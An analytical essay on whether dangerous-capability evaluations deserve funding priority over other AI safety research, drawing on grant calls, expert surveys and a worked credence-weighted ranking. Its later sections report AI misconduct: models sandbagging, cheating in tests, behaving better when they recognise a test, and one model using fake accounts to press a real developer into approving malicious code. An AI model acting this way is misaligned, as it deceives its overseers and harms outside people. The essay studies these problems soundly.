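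The survey is decent evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the judgement of most of her colleagues. But she chose whom to ask, and the respondents included Christiano and at least two of her colleagues at Open Philanthropy. She also told people to ignore the good that the same time and money could do elsewhere, so the answers can't show whether testing ranked above other research. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a director of Apollo, was as confident as he ever is on such questions that the programme would do good, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

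Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the four with no idea. He thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even if the tests worked, he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do once models became dangerous. He wanted immediate hard limits on AI capabilities, and thought tests might help set and enforce them. Better benchmarks wouldn't have removed his doubts, because they came from pessimism about what developers would do with a warning.

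Oliver Habryka leaned positive but worried about what the grants would pay for. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training a leading language model to act in many games, but that training runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine.

A critic later pointed out that two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing AI agents. Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton received about $1.05 million for a software engineering benchmark, and his stated goal was to build intelligent agents. Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon received about $550,000 for a benchmark of office and software work, and Neubig had co-founded a company that was developing an agent to write software. The criticism also applies to FutureHouse, which aims to automate science. The three grants total about $4.5 million, or 18% of the programme.

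Open Philanthropy had answered much of this in advance. It had excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents. At the webinar, Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, said that researchers would need to put some effort into building a capable agent to show accurately what existing models could do, but that most of the work should be measurement. According to the slides, researchers could also keep some benchmarks private to reduce the risk.

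Nadeau was right that the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because a test with a badly built agent makes a model look safer than it is. A funder can also check fairly easily whether it received the benchmark it paid for. But neither point addresses the risk that developers will train their models to do well on a published benchmark. Open Philanthropy took that risk seriously enough to ask, in its 2025 call, for guidance on how to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming targets. Nobody has measured how much these grants sped up AI, if at all.

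### Why the funder asked again

In its second call, in 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $200,000 to $5 million per project and based its case on if-then commitments. Like Barnes, it thought people with very different forecasts of AI progress could agree on such commitments. But the commitments also require a test for whether a model has reached the threshold, and Open Philanthropy didn't think the existing tests were good enough.

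Some of the tests were already too easy. By November 2024, eight months after the FutureHouse grant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. LAB-Bench also didn't test whether a model could help someone with a biology project from beginning to end, and Cybench didn't test whether a model could discover the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaw. Open Philanthropy wanted tests with tasks that take world-class experts days, hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence of danger. Anthropic's biology tests fell short of that standard too, as the company acknowledged in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

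Evaluators also struggled to predict what the next model would do, or how much the current one would improve with better prompts and tools. Open Philanthropy hoped that researchers could find cheap tests that would predict the results of expensive ones, so that evaluators would know when to run the expensive ones.

The third problem was access to models, which Open Philanthropy expected to get worse as companies protected them more tightly. It asked for research on cryptographic methods that could let a company prove how its model had performed on an outsider's test without handing over the model, though it acknowledged that this would take significant breakthroughs.

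The 2025 call focused more narrowly on catastrophe than the first. Open Philanthropy was most interested in testing whether agents could automate AI research, master unfamiliar environments where others work against them, undermine human oversight, or carry out cyberattacks. Biological weapons weren't on this list, though applicants could propose other capabilities if they explained how each could lead to a catastrophe.

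People who did evaluations helped shape both calls. Beth Barnes of METR and Percy Liang, who later led the Stanford project, commented on a draft of the first, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo commented on the second. This makes it harder to treat the funder's money as demand from outside the field.

Open Philanthropy had a policy need in mind, but it also took beliefs into account. It chose this work because the results would be useful to people whose beliefs differed. This is close to the reasoning behind a credence-weighted ranking, though Open Philanthropy didn't publish any weights. The disagreement it had in mind was mostly about how quickly AI would improve, and it hardly discussed how hard alignment would be in either call. Someone could accept its whole argument and still think, as Soares did, that a clear warning wouldn't lead to a solution.

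### Money for other safety research

Beliefs about alignment were much more prominent in a separate call that Open Philanthropy opened in 2025. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with more available if the proposals were good enough. Open Philanthropy was concerned that AI systems might develop goals nobody gave them. It also suspected that current methods of control would work less well as AI became more capable, and doubted that fixing this would be a straightforward engineering problem.

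Seven of the 21 areas were about making models more transparent. Another ten were about attacking safety measures to find their weaknesses, or studying misbehaviour such as a model pretending to be aligned during training. The rest covered theory, clearer thinking about risks, and new approaches to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites. Several of these involved testing safety measures or a model's conduct, but none was a test of dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy directed people who wanted to improve capability evaluations to its other call.

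MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the 2025 grants from the funder's technical safety team at more than $150 million, six times the total for the 2023 benchmark call. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluations had crowded out other research by 2025.

The evidence for 2024 is less clear. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it was slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety work and that it was catching up in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* estimates that 68% of about $50 million in AI safety spending in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That estimate is unconfirmed, and the funder's own total for the year is $168 million, though this includes security and training new people. Evaluations may have taken a large share of a small technical budget that year, but other projects lost funding only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise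 have paid for them. Staff time may have limited its grants more than money did, as was still the case in 2026.

Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to AISI's bounties for new evaluations and to SafeBench, a benchmark competition from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In October 2024, the Audacious Project's donors gave METR and RAND $38 million, more than the total for Open Philanthropy's 2023 call.

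Most of the funder's largest recent grants are for work other than capability tests. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for alignment research at Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which works mainly on AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Measurement still gets substantial support, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is expanding its benchmarks. But the Resolution grant is more than six times what the 2023 call spent on tests.

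## How surveyed experts rated evaluation work

Cotra's 2023 survey left open whether capability tests were a better use of money than other safety research. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. By their count, six of the ten highest-rated areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also produced Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, published the ranking in May 2025. O'Brien and colleagues chose their questions to help funders decide where to put money in the next few years.

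### How the ranking worked

O'Brien and colleagues grouped the areas into 20 categories, such as robustness and interpretability. Each respondent picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and read a short description of each area. They then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

The statement about importance was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement about tractability was that roughly $10 million in extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

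O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Multiplying favours areas that do fairly well on both statements, since two 4s give 16 but a 5 and a 3 give 15. The table lists the top ten of the 76 ranked areas and three others for comparison, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
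|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for persuasion, situational awareness, scheming and other deception | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests for cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
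| 6 | Finding hidden abilities and preventing sandbagging | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security where many AI agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
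| 15 | AI control | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (part of agent foundations) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |

The six evaluation areas are presumably tests for weapons, deception and cyber abilities, searches for hidden abilities, tests of groups of agents, and estimates of cyber threats. Not all of this is strictly dangerous capability evaluation. For instance, research on groups of agents includes measuring altruism and spite, which are propensities rather than capabilities.

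The count also depends on how O'Brien and colleagues divided the list. About a dozen of the 105 entries concern evaluations of some kind, so evaluation had more chances to appear near the top than AI control, which had only one entry of its own.

### Three or four people per score

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area. Those 53 made 546 assessments, about five per area. That is very little to base a ranking on, and O'Brien and colleagues asked readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

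One rater can change some of these scores a lot. Three people rated the weapons tests, and if one of them had marked the tests one point lower on each question, the tests' score would have fallen from 20.22 to 17.33 and their rank from second to fourteenth.

The tests for weapons, deception and cyber abilities were in the same category, so mostly the same three or four people probably rated all of them. Their high scores shouldn't count as three independent endorsements. The category's remaining area was tests of whether AI can automate AI research, an ability that companies now treat as one of the most important to track. It got too few ratings for O'Brien and colleagues to rank it, and they dropped 28 other areas for the same reason, including methods for auditing AI systems.

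The result for hidden abilities is more reliable because sixteen people rated this area, more than any other, and they agreed closely. The published average and variance for tractability imply that twelve of them chose 4 and four chose 5, so all sixteen thought $10 million would help. Research on evaluation methods also did well, with a promise score of 17.40. Fourteen people rated its importance and fifteen rated its tractability.

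Most of these people probably work on evaluations themselves. O'Brien and colleagues began by choosing papers that were good examples of each area and inviting their first authors and some co-authors. The example for deception tests was a paper co-written by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. O'Brien and colleagues then asked people to rate only subjects they knew well, which kept out uninformed guesses but also let people rate their own fields. Because the answers were anonymous, they couldn't check whether anyone had been too generous.

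Self-interest can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because researchers in other areas could also have rated their own work highly. Eleven people rated embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and gave it only middling scores. Ten people rated the use of AI feedback to train other AI systems and gave it 3.10 for importance and 2.80 for tractability. Evaluators may still be more optimistic about their own work than theorists are about theirs.

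### What $10 million can buy in two years

Tests did well when experts judged what $10 million could achieve by about 2027. This isn't surprising, because an evaluator can often build a useful test in two years, and Open Philanthropy had paid for whole benchmarks with grants of less than $3 million. Tests for weapons-related capabilities had the highest tractability score of all 76 ranked areas.

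Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to find out what a model knows about the world even if its answers don't reveal it. This would be very useful if the model were trying to deceive people. Eight people gave it 4.25 for importance, the same score as estimating cyber threats, but only 3.25 for tractability, where estimating cyber threats scored 4.25. Because of that one-point difference, it ranked 30 places below estimating cyber threats, which came ninth.

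The top ten is very different when the areas are ranked by importance alone. Evaluation still looks important but no longer dominates. Of the six evaluation areas, only the tests for deception and the tests for weapons remain in the top ten. Research on how language models reason moves up, along with several kinds of computer security, including controls on who can access a model. Eliciting latent knowledge rises from 39th to a tie for 19th.

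O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their definitions put long-term research at a disadvantage. They published a separate list of areas that seemed important but hard to advance quickly, including eliciting latent knowledge. A funder with $10 million to spend in two years has good reason to use their main ranking, but someone choosing what to study for the next decade has much less reason to care about progress by a particular date.

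The importance question has a different weakness. Respondents rated their agreement that an area would "significantly reduce" the risk, so they could give the same 5 to research that would halve the risk and research that would cut it by a tenth. The threshold for severe harm was also low compared with the disasters that worry many people in the field. An accident that killed 200 people would count, as would human extinction, but respondents could not give extra weight to research that would prevent extinction.

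The respondents were also rating what would happen if people put the solutions into use. Nate Soares doubted that people would do so, telling Cotra that nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous models. A respondent who shared his doubts could still have given tests a high score.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask respondents how hard they expected alignment to be. A respondent might rate weapons tests highly because they expect alignment to be easy and terrorism to be the main danger, or rate deception tests highly because they expect alignment to be difficult, but the ratings don't reveal those beliefs. The results therefore aren't a ranking weighted by how likely experts think each level of difficulty is, and nobody can derive one from a single average for each area.

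O'Brien and colleagues concluded that dangerous capability evaluations were still underfunded relative to their importance. Five of the 31 respondents who prioritised such work or related areas gave some direct support for this, writing that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. But five comments are weak evidence about a whole field, especially when donors had given METR and RAND $38 million for this work only a few months earlier.

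### Testing as something companies should do

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote that their results agreed with an earlier survey, which they interpreted as finding that dangerous capability evaluations were among the most promising research directions. In that survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, rather than which research directions were most promising.

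The survey went to 92 experts in late April 2023 and had 51 responses by 8 May, a much higher response rate than O'Brien and colleagues achieved. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the rest were at universities, think tanks or nonprofits. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the potential for misuse or the ability to manipulate people.

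Forty-four people strongly agreed with this statement, six somewhat agreed, and one answered "I don't know". Nobody disagreed. The average score was 1.88, second only to the 1.90 for assessing risks before releasing a model. Employees of AI companies agreed as strongly as other respondents. The survey took place several months before any company had published a frontier safety framework.

This is very strong support, but the respondents supported nearly everything. All 50 practices had a positive average score, and about 85% of people agreed with a typical practice. Even the least popular practice, notifying other companies before releasing powerful models, averaged 0.44. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. They didn't specify when companies should start a practice or how much they should spend on it, and they didn't ask respondents for their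 reasons.

Respondents could strongly agree with testing whether they thought a company needed two evaluators or two hundred, and they didn't have to choose between practices. Ranking research requires deciding where an extra researcher or an extra million dollars would do the most good, and work that everyone agrees is necessary can still rank low. For example, nearly every doctor thinks clinics should measure blood pressure, but few would put better blood pressure monitors at the top of a list of medical research priorities.

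Respondents were a little more divided on whether companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though 47 of the 51 agreed. Average agreement was 1.36 among company employees, compared with 1.91 in both academia and civil society. The difference wasn't statistically significant with so few respondents, but one would expect company employees to agree less, since they would have to do the pausing.

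Policy documents also show widespread agreement on testing. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reviews 13 documents proposing ways to reduce AI risks. Some kind of testing or auditing appears in 12 of them, more than any other type of measure. The reviewers warned that how often a measure appears doesn't necessarily show how important it is.

Interviews about what excites people in the field are a little closer to a ranking. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that interviewees were most excited about governance research, black-box evaluations (tests that don't look inside the model), and mechanistic interpretability. But in the O'Brien survey, which asked people what $10 million would achieve, the closest match to mechanistic interpretability came only 60th, and the seven people who rated its importance disagreed sharply.

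### Rankings published in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the O'Brien survey in 2026, or published another that rates capability tests against a wide range of technical safety research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the largest recent exercise, a Delphi study, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds, but it ranks risks instead. The researchers asked 272 participants how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it, but not which measures would work. An expert could rank dangerous capabilities as a very serious risk and still think that more tests would do little about it.

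*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked possible work with help from more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Developing ways to audit the security of AI companies and their systems came seventh for importance. Writing specifications for top-tier security red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security guidance.

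These results are about protecting AI systems and the infrastructure around them, so they provide little information about tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Three of the report's authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and model evaluations. Gekker and colleagues disclosed that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

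*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the clearest recent statement in favour of evaluation research, though it gives no scores. It describes better evaluations of dangerous capabilities as work that may be critical within several months. It also acknowledges that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

Because of that weakness, specialists surveyed today might consider better weapons tests even more important, but be less confident that $10 million and two years would be enough to produce them. O'Brien and colleagues collected their last responses in March 2025, almost a year before Anthropic reported that even a large laboratory trial had left it unsure how much biological risk its models posed.

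## How evaluation work ranks if alignment is easy, hard or in between

Two years before the O'Brien survey, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on its research strategy. The essay divides the possible difficulty of alignment, from very easy to impossible, into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. One could compare evaluation with other research in each scenario. Anthropic also argued that finding out how safe AI systems are would help in all three.

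In the optimistic scenario, the methods that companies already had in 2023 are largely enough to align advanced AI. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. The main remaining dangers are misuse and AI's effects on jobs and the balance of power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a great deal of scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers look for a solution.

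This section considers worlds in which alignment is easy, intermediate or hard. "Hard" includes the near-pessimistic case but excludes the fully pessimistic one, in which no research could lead to a solution.

Anthropic planned for a range of scenarios by looking for better ways to make AI systems safe and better ways to tell how safe they are. If alignment is easy, good measurements can show that a system is safe. If it is of intermediate difficulty, they can show whether the remaining risk is low. If it is practically impossible, they can help persuade the rest of the world to stop. An Anthropic employee who answered questions about the strategy said that the staff's views averaged out to roughly equal probabilities for each scenario, because so little evidence favoured any of them.

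### How far the argument covers capability tests

"Telling how safe a system is" covers much more than testing for dangerous capabilities. Most of the examples Anthropic gave in 2023 were other kinds of research, such as interpretability and the study of how models apply their training to new situations. Capability tests were mainly part of the company's plan to commit to developing models past certain thresholds only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

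If alignment is easy, capability tests are mostly useful against misuse. A developer can train a well-behaved model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but users may trick it, and a thief who steals the model can train the refusals away. Developers can use tests to learn which abilities need safeguards and how much to spend on them. But an extra evaluator probably adds only moderate value, because companies and governments have plenty of reason to test for misuse anyway.

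Evaluators can do more good if alignment is of intermediate difficulty, because a warning then gives developers time to fix a problem. But capability tests don't fix anything themselves, so the value of the year's delay that Barnes hoped for depends on how many people are working on alignment methods and whether they have anything promising to try.

The argument is weaker if alignment is hard. A capability test can show that a model could cause a catastrophe, but it can't show that aligning such a model is impossible, and a government would probably want evidence of that before agreeing to a long halt. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI. A model that behaves well on every test might be aligned, or it might be deceiving its testers. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart was nearly impossible without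 interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it.

Capability tests are still valuable if alignment is hard, because a model that can't do serious harm is safe even if it is deceptive. This holds for as long as models lack the dangerous abilities and evaluators can be confident that they lack them.

### A worked example

A credence-weighted ranking combines these judgements in one score for each research area:

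score = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × value of extra effort in it)

"Extra effort" could mean ten more people working on an area for a year. The word "extra" matters because the first ten evaluators in the world probably did more good than the next ten will.

The values below are invented to match the reasoning above. Evaluation has some value at every level of difficulty, while work on current alignment methods is worth a lot at intermediate difficulty and little if alignment is easy or hard. Foundational theory, which looks for entirely new ways of understanding intelligent systems, is worth most if current methods won't work.

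| Research area | Value if easy | Value if intermediate | Value if hard | Moderate's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4.3 | 5.55 |
| Improving current alignment methods | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Foundational theory | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.05 |

The moderate gives the easy, intermediate and hard scenarios credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so evaluation scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.3. The pessimist's credences are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, which give evaluation a score of 5.55. Evaluation ranks first for both, although they disagree about which area ranks second. With equal credences, close to what the Anthropic employee described, evaluation scores 4.3, current methods 3.0 and theory 1.7.

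Much of evaluation's apparent strength here comes from the choice of values. Evaluation has a higher value than theory in every column, so no set of credences could put theory ahead. Someone who thinks theory is the only real hope if alignment is hard would assign different values.

The moderate's ranking is also very close. If extra evaluation work were worth 4 at intermediate difficulty instead of 5, its score would drop to 3.8, below current methods. Crowding alone could reduce its value that much, since evaluators already make up between a tenth and a quarter of the field. Evaluation work would also fall below current methods if the moderate kept the hard scenario at 0.2 and raised the intermediate one above 0.6.

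### Results that nobody acts on

The table assumes that people use what evaluators find. If companies and governments act on only a fraction *r* of the results, and the rest do no good, evaluation's score is multiplied by *r*.

For the moderate, evaluation ranks first only if *r* is above about 0.93 (4.0 divided by 4.3). For the pessimist, *r* only has to be above 0.55, because theory is far behind. A moderate therefore needs much more faith in companies and governments than a pessimist does to put evaluation first.

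Applying this discount only to evaluation is a little unfair, since alignment methods are also useless if companies ignore them. If companies adopted 90% of the useful methods, the moderate's cut-off would fall from 0.93 to 0.84. But companies often have a commercial reason to adopt these methods, because customers want models that follow instructions. They have less reason to welcome a test result that means delaying a product.

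People may also respond differently to evaluation results in different scenarios. A company loses some customers by restricting answers about pathogens, but it could lose its whole business in a halt. Nate Soares's doubts in Cotra's 2023 survey were about the hard case. If people act on every result in the easy and intermediate scenarios but on only a tenth of the results in the hard one, the pessimist's score for evaluation falls from 5.55 to 1.77, the lowest of the three areas. Someone pessimistic about both alignment and politics therefore has little reason to do this work.

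Nobody has measured *r*, but some evidence suggests that companies act on results about misuse. In a public reply to a critic in October 2026, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had very strong biological safeguards because it had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models helped people. He added that it had blocked possible attempts to use the models for biological weapons, and he listed the safeguards among the safety measures that had cost the company a lot of business. Amodei was defending his own record, but the safeguards exist and customers have complained about them.

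There is less evidence that a capability result can stop a company. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Companies can evidently slow down when they are worried enough, but these two were reacting to a wave of incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved, rather than to a score that had crossed a threshold.

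Cotra, who now works on investigations at METR, thinks a shortage of usable evidence is part of the problem. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, so she wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence instead of focusing on checking those claims, and to publish as much of it as they can. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, but they could use published findings to copy a safety measure that worked elsewhere. Scientists outside the industry could use the findings to form their own views and to tell which evaluators do careful work.

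If Cotra is right, *r* depends partly on how evaluators work. A company can ignore a one-line judgement that a risk is low or high more easily than a detailed finding that other companies and scientists have examined. But METR had to leave out most of its best evidence when it published its assessment of research at Anthropic, so evaluators only partly control how much detail they can publish.

### The objection that tests let companies off the hook

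An adviser to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has argued that evaluation work does more harm than good and that funders should stop expanding it. The adviser's first argument is an extreme version of the discount for inaction. Apollo had listed conditions for auditing to work, including laws requiring outside audits and laws requiring action after a worrying result. The adviser wrote that no such laws existed, and knew of no model that a company had blocked, postponed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. On this view, the tests are worth little until governments ban dangerous capabilities, and they draw people and money away from campaigning for a ban.

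The adviser next claims that evaluators shift the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about almost everything else, including how to make it safe. The adviser therefore thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before they continue. Evaluators instead let companies carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Britain's AISI doesn't even claim that its tests can show that a model is safe.

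If this is right, evaluation could have negative value when alignment is hard. A good test result could reassure a government into allowing a project it might otherwise have stopped. Setting evaluation's value in the hard scenario at −2 lowers the moderate's score to 2.7 and the pessimist's to −0.05, which means the pessimist would prefer that nobody did the work.

The adviser also doubts that evaluators are independent. Companies decide when evaluators get access and what they may reveal, and many evaluators used to work at the companies. Some insiders told the adviser they couldn't criticise a company publicly without losing access.

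The simplest of several replies was that some relevant laws exist, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that evaluators had helped bring them about. This is correct, but it answers only part of the objection, because none of these laws bans a dangerous capability outright.

Others argued that the adviser had the order backwards. Lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody has developed or an audit that no organisation can carry out. If evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their work compulsory. Barnes had the same plan in 2023, and Europe's code of practice, which asks companies to use outside evaluators, is fairly good evidence for it.

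One critic of the essay compared AI with medicines. American drug companies haven't always had to prove that their products are safe and effective. Congress gave regulators much stronger powers in 1962, building on earlier laws, after a public outcry over a disaster. Until something similar happens with AI, the public has to make the case for regulation. Evaluators didn't put that burden of proof on the public, and alarming results may help to shift it.

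This is a good answer to the claim that evaluators created the problem, but it doesn't address the worry about false reassurance. Another reader thought the adviser had overstated the case, but pointed out that telling a busy politician "this model can't cause a catastrophe yet" may, even if true, make the politician complacent and less prepared for the next model. METR's staff accept this risk when they try to stay neutral and explain what they find.

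In a small field, people will always move between companies and evaluators, as they do between banks and financial regulators. Companies' control over access is a more serious problem for evaluators' independence, though one company has improved its terms. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis, but it offered the access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

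The adviser suggested giving the money to ControlAI instead, so this isn't a neutral judgement about where money does most good. But the worked example does leave out campaigning, since it compares only three kinds of research. A campaign that got governments to act on test results would also make the tests more valuable. Each 0.1 it added to *r* would raise evaluation's score by 0.43 for the moderate and by about 0.56 for the pessimist. Successful evaluation work would also make campaigning more valuable, although the two compete for money.

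### How policy demand makes the work more valuable

Laws and promises affect the ranking because they change *r*, the share of results that people act on. Suppose *r* is 0.5 without them. Evaluation then scores 2.15 for the moderate and 2.78 for the pessimist, and comes second for both. If new rules raise *r* to 0.95, while the tests and both people's credences about alignment stay the same, the scores rise to 4.09 and 5.27, and evaluation comes first for both.

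A researcher who moves into evaluation after a government passes a law may be following demand, the merits of the work, or both, because the law creates jobs and also makes it more likely that somebody will use the results. Someone who would have ranked evaluation second in 2022 could reasonably rank it first after companies began to publish safety frameworks. Likewise, a donor who pays for tests because governments want them may still be considering what does the most good.

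Evaluators also helped to create the demand through good early work, and that demand made later work more valuable.

Some kinds of demand raise *r* more than others. Under the European code, a company that finds an unacceptable risk is supposed to hold back the model. A rule that only requires a company to publish a summary may lead to action if journalists or investors read it. A government can also create demand for tests and then largely ignore them, as the US government reportedly did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

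More demand can also lower the value of an extra evaluator. If ten companies each hire a team to run similar biology tests, an eleventh team will probably find little new. Policy demand therefore raises the value of evaluation as a whole more reliably than it raises the value of an extra evaluator.

### When models hide what they can do

Sandbagging calls for a different kind of discount, because a model that deliberately underperforms looks safer than it is. This matters most in the hard scenario, where a model is more likely to have aims of its own and so a reason to hide an ability. If alignment is easy, models should mostly try their best when a developer asks them to.

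Suppose sandbagging cuts the value of evaluation in the hard scenario from 6 to 2. Evaluation then loses its lead in both the moderate's and the pessimist's rankings, even if people act on every result. Its score falls to 3.5 for the moderate, behind current methods at 4.0, and to 2.75 for the pessimist, behind theory at 3.05.

The moderate's ranking is again more fragile. Evaluation loses its lead for the moderate once its value in the hard scenario falls below 4.5, while for the pessimist the value has to fall to about 2.4. The pessimist's ranking is more robust, even though the pessimist thinks the hard scenario is much more likely, because evaluation starts much further ahead of the next best area.

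The size of the discount should depend on what a test is for. Sandbagging can make a dangerous model look harmless but not the reverse, so a reassuring result loses much of its value while an alarming one stays nearly as informative as before.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and has a test that would detect the ability 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. But if a model with the ability would hide it half the time, the test would detect it only 45% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 35%. In either case, if the test does find the ability, the evaluator can be confident that the model has it, as long as the model didn't cheat.

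If a test is meant to persuade the world to stop, it has to produce alarming results, and sandbagging mainly delays those. Sandbagging is a far bigger problem for tests meant to support a claim that a model is safe, and by 2026 companies were using many capability results to support such claims.

The evidence from 2025 was fairly reassuring about sandbagging. AISI had seen models underperform only when told to. That summer, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take a lot more work, so the finding is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

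Models have become much better at recognising tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the rate rose from one or two percent in an earlier model to about a fifth in an experimental one. A model did more covert harm when researchers reduced its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it. Some of the good behaviour that evaluators see is therefore probably a response to the test.

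A model can recognise that it is being tested and still do its best rather than sandbag. The immediate damage from this awareness is to tests of conduct, which rely on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that it might weaken the results of Anthropic's own alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Capability evaluators have better defences, such as fine-tuning the model on the task, although that takes time and the developer's cooperation.

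The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 shows how hard the results can be to interpret. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

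AISI set out to measure an ability and also learned something important about conduct. But the test harmed people outside it, and a full estimate of the value of extra evaluation work should subtract such harm.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether training had improved the models or the models had become more aware of being evaluated. This is a small version of the problem that Anthropic described in 2023. Two organisations with unusually good access couldn't agree on whether the improvement was evidence for a world where alignment is easier.

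A cut from 6 to 2 therefore looks too large for capability tests on the evidence from 2025, but much more plausible for tests of conduct. It could become realistic for capability tests too if models begin to hide abilities on their own initiative and training fails to reveal them.

### What METR found in late 2026

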